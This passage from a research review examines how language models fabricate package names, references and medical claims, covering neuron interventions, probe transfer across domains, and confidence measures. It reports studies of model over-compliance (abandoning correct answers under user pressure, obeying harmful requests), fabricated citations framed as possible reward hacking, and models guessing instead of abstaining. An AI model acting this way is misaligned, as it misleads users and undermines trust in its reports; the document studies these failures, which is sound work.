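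Liu and colleagues also edited five randomly chosen blocks to check whether the location mattered. On average, the three models invented 15% of the package names after the targeted edit and 22% after the random one. The unedited models invented about 44% on a larger set of similar prompts. Choosing the right blocks helped, but most of the improvement came from the training itself. The study did not test whether the same blocks affect references or medical claims.

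### Do the neurons cause the errors?

To test whether the H-neurons also cause errors, Gao and colleagues weakened and strengthened them and measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), repeating false information from the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right", and obeying harmful requests.

Strengthening the neurons generally increased all four behaviours, and weakening them reduced them, though not always smoothly. Gao and colleagues call the common element over-compliance, meaning that the model gives users what they seem to want even when it is false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents a package for the same reason that it agrees with a mistaken user. This could apply in any domain, because people ask for packages, papers and medical advice in much the same way. But none of the four tests counts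 false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the results do not show that the neurons cause fabrication when the prompt contains no false claim or pressure from the user.

The H-neurons also seem to arise before post-training. When Gao and colleagues applied the same detectors to the base models, the AUROC was above chance in all six, and above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. Post-training had also changed these neurons less than most others. Both findings fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that fabrication begins in pretraining.

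Vaddi and Vaddi measured error rates directly, using three of their models and 200 new questions per subject, and found no statistically significant effect from switching off or amplifying the selected neurons. Switching them off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points in the subject they came from and by 0.01 points in the others. Tripling their activations changed it by less than half a point.

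In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, switching off the neurons significantly lowered accuracy. If these neurons promoted false answers, accuracy should have risen. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

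The way the study selected neurons and scored answers may explain this. It kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, so some may have been more active in true answers, and switching those off could make the model's answers worse. It also counted refusals as wrong. If switching off the neurons made the model less compliant, it may have declined more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia with the neurons switched off, which favours neurons that are safe to remove. The two studies therefore did not test quite the same thing, though these differences do not support the claim that the neurons promote errors.

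Vankadaru and colleagues had no more success with medical questions. They tried changing the neurons with the highest CETT scores, as well as two broader patterns of activity that separated right answers from wrong ones. In 16 combinations of model and question set, none of the targeted changes did significantly better than the controls. Some of these tests were weak because the models had made fewer than 50 errors on the questions set aside for testing. The researchers also changed only one layer at a time, so a signal spread over many layers might have survived.

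Chen and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They found between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of a reference, switched them off in Qwen2.5-32B, and checked how often the model then got that part right.

| Part of the reference | Correct in the unmodified model | Correct with its own neurons off | Correct with random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
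| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Compared with the unmodified model, only titles and authors clearly improved. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven references. Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons, where four of the five parts did better and the fifth did the same. The p-value was 0.062, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05 but the lowest the test could give with only four differences to count. This comparison also makes the improvement look too large, because switching off random neurons did so much damage, especially to titles.

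Changing the neurons for one part of a reference also affected other parts. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct years from 48.5% to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it slightly. Switching off the author neurons made titles worse. When the researchers multiplied the activity of the title neurons by four, only 4.7% of titles and no author lists were correct, which looks more like general damage than a specific increase in fabrication. The probe results suggested that each part of a reference has its own error signal, but the interventions suggest that the parts depend on some of the same neurons.

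### The studies side by side

The models in these studies have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and only Gao and colleagues tested any with more than 32 billion. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

| Study | Model size (billion weights) | Task | Transfer | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 4–70 | Trivia, biomedical questions, invented things | From trivia, 66–76% accuracy on biomedical questions and 43–97% on invented things | Changed over-compliance |
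| Vaddi and Vaddi | 3–8 | Six subjects, including security flaws in code | AUROC 0.78 within a subject, 0.56 across subjects | No effect on error rates |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | 4 | Trivia, Google questions, biomedical questions | AUROC 0.87 from trivia to biomedicine, 0.63 in reverse | Switching neurons off slightly lowered accuracy |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | 7–8 | Medical exams and research questions | AUROC 0.77–0.86 on all sets combined, 0.41–0.90 from one set to another | No reliable control |
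| Chen and colleagues | 24–32 | Parts of computer-science references | In the 32-billion model, AUROC 0.81–0.92 within a part, 0.46–0.59 across parts | Small gains for titles and authors |
| Liu and colleagues | 7–8 | Invented packages | Not tested outside code | Editing blocks of weights reduced invented names, with a smaller reduction for random blocks |

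## Does failed transfer show that the mechanisms differ?

Many detectors work in the domain where researchers trained them and fail elsewhere. The argument that each domain therefore has its own mechanism of fabrication depends on three premises, all open to doubt: that a single mechanism would leave the same signal in the model's activity in every domain, that a detector trained in any one domain would find that signal, and that such detectors do fail in other domains.

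### The case for separate signals

At each layer and token, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, this space has 3,584 dimensions. A probe's weights define a direction in the space, and researchers call it a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

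In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models use one truth direction across tasks. They trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The truth signal was strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral-7B, probing the answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

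On other datasets, most of these probes beat chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's raw scores for the tokens it wrote. The clearest gains were between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms. However, the raw token scores are also computed from the model's internal state. If errors in every domain came with low scores, this comparison would discount a shared signal.

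*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions learned by probes trained on seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biomedicine and maths. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes for similar sets of general questions worked on each other's data, but there was little transfer to or from biomedical questions and maths. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset, and so did the best combination of the six separate probes.

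"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even a cosine of 0.2 would suggest that two probes have something in common, though what they share might be a feature of the text other than its truth.

### How a probe can miss a signal

Probes can fail to transfer even between very simple sentences, as they did between different sets of medical questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10, these probes had an AUROC close to 0 on sentences containing "not", meaning that they ranked the false sentence as truer in almost every false-true pair. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences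 worked both with and without "not". A researcher who looked only at an early layer might have concluded that positive and negative sentences have separate truth signals.

Transfer also depended on the reasoning involved. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. It failed to transfer to lists of five cities, where its AUROC was 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Yet a probe trained on single-step sums did transfer to a different subject, averaging 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

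The best layer for detection also varies. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that it depends on the domain. In Chen and colleagues' study of references, the signal for titles was strongest in the last layer, while an early layer worked best for publication years. Language also affects transfer. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on 772 questions in English or Arabic and tested them on the same questions in the other language. Performance dropped in all six models, although the questions asked for the same facts.

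Sometimes a probe learns the wrong thing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a well-known detector that seemed to identify true sentences but had learned to identify only those without a negation. Its failure on negated sentences shows that the training data were too narrow, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

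A similar problem may explain why one probe failed on citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions, using the 8-billion-weight model Tülu-3-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.947 on statements of the same kind but 0.434 on 4,587 references the model had written. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did about as well on the references. A probe trained on references, however, scored 0.886 on references from other questions.

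Naboulsi warns that the first probe may have been responding to the format of the task. It was trained on complete statements written by someone else, while a reference is a fragment written by the model itself. The references covered US court cases, scientific papers and medical research, so a single probe could handle several subjects when the format stayed the same. Naboulsi tested one small model, in compressed form.

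### General and specific directions together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. They gave Llama-3.3-70B true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instructions.

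A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each, including both of these cases. To look for domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the model's activity, and repeated this several times. Probes trained on what was left still worked in their own domain but performed close to chance in the others.

They also found that plain cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether probes share a signal. The activity has 8,192 dimensions, but most of its variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights for the rest without this affecting their scores much. The researchers therefore used a weighted version:

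similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and the small T means the weights are written as a row. Σ is the covariance of the test data, a table of how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98). Plain cosine similarity accounted for 56%, and was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some where the probes transferred almost perfectly.

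The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements, as the probe trained in that domain usually was, then any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The finding is therefore more a restatement of successful transfer than an explanation of it. But it shows that a low plain cosine, like those Azizian and colleagues report, cannot rule out a shared signal.

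An earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also found that wider training helped. A probe trained on one dataset was 82% accurate on it but only 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing would get 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. Many of the false answers came from another model, GPT-4, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

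Ying and colleagues did not test code, citations or medicine as domains, although their test of agreement with users included some medical exam questions. They also supplied the false statements themselves rather than using ones the model had fabricated.

### How a shared signal can be missed

A simple calculation shows how a detector can fail to transfer even though every domain has the same signal. Suppose the model's activity for an answer is

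activity = y(αs + βd) + noise,

where y is +1 for a false answer and −1 for a true one. The direction s is the same in every domain, and d is specific to one domain. The numbers α and β set how strong the two signals are. Assume that s and d have length 1, that s and the d of every domain are all at right angles to each other, and that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

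A probe with weights w of length 1 gives each answer a score, w · activity. False answers score m on average and true answers −m, where m = w · (αs + βd). The difference between a random false answer's score and a random true one's therefore averages 2m. Its standard deviation is √2, because the noise in the two scores is independent. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2m/√2) = Φ(√2 m),

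where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Let α = 0.25 and β = 0.49. Because the noise is equal in all directions, the ideal probe for one domain points along αs + βd. This gives m = √(α² + β²) ≈ 0.55 and an AUROC of Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78. In another domain, the probe's weight on the old d picks up only noise, so m falls to α²/√(α² + β²) ≈ 0.11 and the AUROC to Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56. A probe using only s would have m = α = 0.25 and an AUROC of Φ(0.35) ≈ 0.64 in every domain.

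The ideal probe does worse in new domains than s alone because its training data doesn't distinguish the shared part of the signal from the domain-specific part. Training on more domains gradually solves this. With equal amounts of data from K domains, the best single probe points along αs + (β/K)(d₁ + … + d_K), so the domain-specific parts shrink as K grows.

| Probe | AUROC in a training domain | AUROC in a new domain |
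|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1 domain | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Trained on 6 domains | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Trained on 40 domains | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Shared direction only | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The values 0.78 and 0.56 match the averages that Vaddi and Vaddi found for neuron detectors. Because α and β were chosen to give these values, the match shows only that a drop of this size is compatible with a shared signal, not that their models have one. In the example, two probes from different domains have a cosine similarity of 0.21, and the best combination of six probes scores only 0.61 on a seventh domain. Azizian and colleagues took similar results as evidence that no shared direction exists. The table also suggests one reason training on 40 datasets might reveal a shared signal that training on six does not, though the studies differ in many other ways.

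Success after joint training can be misleading too. If the domains shared no signal (α = 0 and β = 0.55), a probe trained on six of them would still score 0.62 in each by adding up six unrelated directions, but it would score 0.50 in a seventh. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. A stricter test would leave one domain out of training, for example by training a probe on invented packages and references together and testing it on false claims about drugs. No published study appears to have done this.

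The example is much simpler than a real model. Real noise varies greatly by direction, specific signals may overlap, and a probe trained on limited data would do worse than the ideal one. The shared signal may also vary in strength. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the more facts a model cannot produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full probe. A shared direction might therefore work less well in a domain the model knows poorly.

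### Invented names in long answers

Some detectors do transfer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented entities, such as names, dates and references, while a model writes. They used about 25,000 answers, mostly long, to prompts about general topics, famous people, scholarly references and court cases, and to some trivia questions. Claude searched the web to check each entity, and the probes learned to give high scores to tokens in entities that Claude could not confirm.

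| Test | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, like the training data | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Long answers about health | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Maths problems | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The probes did as well on health questions, which were not in the training data, as on the kind of prompt they were trained on. This is the best evidence so far that one detector can cover both references and medical answers. But health was not entirely new, because the training topics included some biology. The study also did not test code. The labels contain errors too. Claude's labels matched a human's for 84% of 50 entities, and in a separate test Claude missed about a fifth of the errors the researchers had planted.

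The maths result needs more caution because answer length may explain part of it. A maths answer has no entities to check, so Obeso and colleagues scored each answer by its highest-scoring token. A longer answer has more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems probably lead to both longer answers and more errors.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and more trivia data did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. A detector trained on trivia could therefore fail on long medical answers partly because they are long.

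### Conflicting results on biomedical questions

Azizian and colleagues found biomedical questions isolated from the rest, but Gao and colleagues' trivia detectors had some success on the same collection, BioASQ. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a trivia detector did better on biomedical questions than on trivia, and Obeso and colleagues saw no drop on health questions.

Differences between the tasks may be part of the explanation. The health questions call for long answers full of names and figures, much like Obeso and colleagues' training data. BioASQ questions are about research findings, and their answers may be quite different from answers to trivia questions.

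The detectors also read different tokens. Gao and colleagues used the words that carry the answer. Azizian and colleagues took their main results from the stop token, which marks the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues found a weaker signal there. The activity that Azizian and colleagues recorded at that token grouped mainly by dataset and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. They got similar results from the token just before it, which may not be part of the answer either.

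The studies also judge success differently. Gao and colleagues compared their detectors with random neurons, while Azizian and colleagues compared theirs with a probe trained on the biomedical questions. If a detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 on its own data to 0.65 on biomedical questions, it would beat guessing but fall well short of a probe trained on those questions. Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.40 would become 0.60.

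These differences could account for the conflict, but nobody has varied them one at a time on the same set of answers. Until someone does, the isolation of biomedical questions is weak evidence that medical errors have their own mechanism.

### Signals and mechanisms

Even with a perfect detector, failed transfer would not show that the mechanisms differ, because one mechanism can produce several signals. A model that lacks a fact might always fall back on a familiar pattern, such as a common ending for a drug name or a common prefix for a package name. The activity that accompanies this fallback could still differ between drug names and package names.

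A probe may also detect a signal that plays no part in producing the error. Obeso and colleagues ran their probes on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe run on another model's text cannot be detecting the process that produced that text. It probably detects how the model processing the text responds to a doubtful name, whoever wrote it.

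Ying and colleagues tested whether steering Llama-3.1-8B along their directions influences its answers to 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions raised the log of their ratio by 0.05 on average, so the odds of the right answer rose by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, so the odds fell by about 7%.

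This suggests that the general direction is better for detecting errors than for preventing them. But both effects were small, and they were smallest when the model already favoured the wrong answer. The researchers think the general direction did worse partly because its training data included cases of agreeing with users, which have little to do with factual questions.

### When transfer succeeds

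Successful transfer doesn't prove that the mechanism is shared either, because a detector may pick up something else that the domains have in common. In *Rift* (2026), detectors trained on a model's lies about geography, science or history each had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the detectors may have been responding to the template.

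Difficulty can have the same effect. Suppose that half the packages and half the references in a test are obscure, and that a model gets 60% of the obscure ones wrong and 10% of the others. A probe that detected only whether an item was obscure would have an AUROC of 0.77 in both domains without any information about whether a particular answer was true. This may have helped Obeso and colleagues' probes, because the researchers counted an entity as invented if Claude found too little information about it. Some real but obscure names were probably labeled invented as a result.

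Naboulsi checked for this with a second predictor based on how often a base model gave any citation when asked the same question. Its AUROC was only 0.52, compared with 0.886 for the probe trained on references, so difficulty measured this way does not explain that probe's success. But the measure was coarse, with only five possible values per question.

The choice of metric can also make transfer look better or worse than it is. *HalluScan* (2026) uses F1, which combines the share of errors that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. In that study, 93% of the scientific answers were false, compared with only 2.5% of the common-sense answers. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific answers and 0.05 on the common-sense ones, although it can't tell true from false in either group.

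A detector may also transfer because it responds to missing knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe that transfers from invented packages to invented drugs might detect only that the model has no stored knowledge of either. It could still miss an error like the one about Karpathy, where the model recalled a real paper.

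## Does the model's confidence warn of errors equally in each domain?

If models fabricate because they are guessing, their confidence should be low whenever they invent a package, a reference or a clinical claim. An error that a model makes with high confidence, and repeats each time someone asks the same question, may have another cause, such as a false statement in the training text.

### Three measures of confidence

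The first measure is token probability, the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. *Functional Entropy* (2026), by Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, includes a version that averages over the whole answer:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

where p₁ to p_L are the probabilities of the answer's L tokens. An average can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, and one token, the start of an invented function name, with a probability of 0.2. The average is still 0.92. Bouchard and colleagues therefore also test the lowest probability in the answer, which here is 0.2.

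The second measure is agreement. Researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and check whether the answers match. Wording gets in the way, because "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" are the same answer. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are. With M groups that hold shares q₁ to q_M of the answers,

semantic entropy = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + … + q_M log₂ q_M).

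*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The maximum for four answers is 2, and *HalluScan* divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.75. Four incorrect answers of "Toronto" would score 0, the same as four correct answers of "Ottawa". Semantic entropy can therefore detect inconsistent answers, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time.

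The third measure is stated confidence. The user asks the model how sure it is, and it replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". This works with any chatbot, but the reply is also generated text and need not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

### Good calibration on average can hide a bad domain

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and takes 100 questions in each of three domains. It gets 95 right in code, 90 in medicine and 55 in references. That is 240 out of 300, or 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is overconfident by 25 percentage points in references, and a user who accepts any answer the model gives with at least 80% confidence will accept all 45 wrong answers in that domain.

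Two data-protection laws provide a real example of such a split. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a law covers a given matter. The laws were the European Union's GDPR, which people discuss all over the web, and its more recent Saudi counterpart. The models answered 89% to 93% of the GDPR questions correctly but only 29% to 46% of the Saudi ones, and 60% to 71% overall. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference.

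The models' average stated confidence was 0.95 for right answers and 0.84 for wrong ones. Those levels roughly match the models' accuracy on the GDPR, but they are far too high for the Saudi law, which accounted for 82 of the 90 fabricated citations. The average confidence in a fabricated citation was 0.91. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, but the gap between the two laws is too large for the missing answers to explain.

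### References

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied confidence in references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each model list five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented.

The researchers then questioned the model about the titles it had generated. They asked it directly, ten times, whether each work existed and counted how often it answered yes. They also asked indirectly, in three separate sessions, who wrote the work, and had the model rate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The model gave completely different authors from one session to the next for an invented survey of communication complexity, but often gave the same correct authors each time for real works.

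With GPT-4, the indirect questions separated invented titles from real ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question scored 0.89. Both methods worked much less well on the smallest models. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that fabrication is partly a problem of how models generate text, since a model that invents a title can often help detect that it is invented.

Some invented titles passed the test. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". Agreement on the authors showed only that the title resembled that of a well-known book.

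Newer evidence also favours agreement as a sign that a reference is real. Naser, who found that repeated references are usually real, also compared different models. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work in his databases, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that at least three gave. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each garbled version of a real title counts as a separate title that only one model gave. Agreement also partly reflects fame, since famous papers are more likely to appear in several models' lists.

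Asking models for a verdict works less well. *GhostCite* asked 13 models which of 100 references were valid, when half were. They averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing, even with web search enabled. The most accurate model, at 56%, caught every invalid reference but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with GPT-4's good results on direct questions. Agrawal and colleagues asked about titles that the model itself had just produced, and AUROC measures only how well those titles were ranked. *GhostCite* used references from published papers and required a single verdict on each, so a model that leaned strongly towards "valid" or "invalid" would do badly even if its ranking were good.

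Invented references mostly look like guesses, because they change when the model answers the same question again. This variation is a warning sign, and it can appear even when the model states high confidence.

### Code

Most studies of model confidence in code examine whether it predicts failed tests. Code can fail tests for reasons other than fabrication, but these studies still show whether the usual warning signs work in this domain.

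Bouchard and colleagues tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database language SQL. Semantic entropy did badly at first because it relies on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and that model put most programs in one group even when they did different things. The researchers replaced that model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input, and called the resulting measure functional entropy.

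On the Python problems, functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, depending on the model, while the token-probability measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. The choice of measure made a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with AUROCs of 0.58 for average token probability, 0.76 for lowest token probability and 0.83 for functional entropy. When these models write a faulty program, they tend to write a different one on the next attempt, much as they tend to change an invented reference when asked again.

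Confidence is a weaker warning of errors in smaller models. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open code models with 7 or 8 billion weights. None of 17 confidence measures reached an AUROC of 0.70 on any combination of model and test set. In one example, CodeLlama, one of the four models, had to write a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It wrote a correct program that compared every pair and an incorrect one that compared only neighbouring numbers, with almost the same average confidence in both.

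On a harder test set, BigCodeBench, two of the models were more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. CodeLlama's average confidence was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones, and none of the programs in its most confident tenth passed. The test set-up may partly explain these results. The other of the two, Qwen2.5-Coder, passed 71.3% of the tasks in one of the easier sets but only 8.2% here, less than half the rate of two similar models. Badly formatted or incomplete programs could explain some of its failures.

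Rathnasuriya and Yang also show that correcting calibration does not necessarily make confidence more useful. They rescaled CodeLlama's confidence to match how often its programs passed on one of the easier sets of tasks. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a failure, fell from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama passed 46% of these tasks, and giving every program a confidence of 46% would produce the same gap (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248). The rescaled confidence matched the average pass rate but was almost useless for identifying which programs failed.

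Post-training can raise confidence without making it more informative. In OpenCoder, another of the four models, average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.869 in the base model to 0.922 after post-training, while AUROC stayed close to 0.5. In DeepSeek-Coder, confidence in failing programs also rose, but AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

These studies and the studies of references tested different models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it applied the same measures to the same four models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, on both general questions and code. The table gives its AUROC scores averaged over the four models.

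| Measure | General questions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being false | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Three of the four measures gave less warning in code, and the fourth, semantic entropy, gave equally little in both domains. The differences are modest, and the scores may overstate how well the weaker measures work. The main results contain more than 500 AUROC values, none below 0.5. With so many weak detectors, some should have scored below 0.5 by chance, so the researchers may have reversed those that did. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the code was correct instead of running it.

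Confidence is an even worse guide to whether code is secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models consistently overestimated how secure their programs were. When the researchers measured confidence by token probability, the typical gap between confidence and the true share of secure programs was about 80 percentage points. That is unsurprising, because common ways of writing code have a high token probability even when they are insecure.

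Package names are closer to references, but in the reruns by Spracklen and colleagues, many invented names came back every time, while others never did. Checking whether a name recurs would therefore catch only the invented names that don't come back consistently.

### Medicine

Some false medical facts behave like guesses. For example, Farquhar and colleagues got changing answers about the cancer drug sotorasib, which semantic entropy would detect. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* describes a related method that asks the same question in different words. The question may be unclear if the answers change with the wording, but the model probably lacks the knowledge if they vary regardless of the wording.

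Other medical errors are likely to stay the same when the question is repeated. The name "dimicillin" sounds like an antibiotic, so ten answers could easily agree that it is one. Outdated advice is another likely case. Doctors in the United States once recommended daily low-dose aspirin to many healthy older adults to prevent a first heart attack, but since 2022 a national panel has advised against starting it at 60 or over. A model trained on decades of the older advice might repeat it with high token probability, perfect agreement across answers and high stated confidence.

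A model's confidence is also harder to measure for clinical advice than for a single fact. Calculating semantic entropy requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. "10 mg once a day" and "5 mg twice a day" add up to the same daily dose, but whether they are equivalent depends on the drug. Confidence measures also miss omissions, the main source of severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues. A model assigns no probability to a test it never mentions, and if it leaves out the same test ten times, its answers agree.

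The case for a common warning sign is therefore reasonable for isolated medical facts but weak for medical advice. Showing that it holds would require asking the same models for drug facts and references, checking both kinds of answer, and calculating all three measures.

### Do models that guess in one area guess in others?

Confidence should also affect whether a model answers at all. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 6,000 short factual questions in six areas, including health, law and software engineering. A software question might be which version of a package introduced a certain feature. The models have no search tools and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

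The benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores knowledge and guessing separately. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions,

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, among those it does not get right. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It was wrong on about 49% of all questions, so its net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) was about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its net score was about −6. The smaller model scored higher despite its much lower accuracy because it abstained more.

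Models have improved greatly since then. In the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it answers wrongly. It still guesses wrongly on roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In April, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, on the older questions.

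A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. The very small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. Frontier models with plenty of knowledge can evidently differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that training strongly influences this tendency.

It is harder to tell whether the tendency is the same in health and software. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in software and law, xAI's Grok 4 in health and science, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business. But these rankings use the net score, which mixes knowledge with guessing. A model that gets 10 of 100 health questions right and abstains on the rest has a net score of 10, and so does one that gets 55 right and 45 wrong. A model could therefore rank higher in some subjects because it knows more about them, even if it guesses equally often in all of them. Comparing hallucination rates by subject would answer the question more directly.

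Other evidence is mixed. The correlation Jung and Gonen found between abstaining on rare items and abstaining on invented ones suggests a general tendency, but Alrajeh's models behaved differently with each law. When no article answered the question, they correctly said so 89% of the time for the GDPR and 50% for the Saudi law. This difference may reflect better knowledge of the GDPR rather than more caution about it, because a model that knows a law well can recognise that it contains no such rule.

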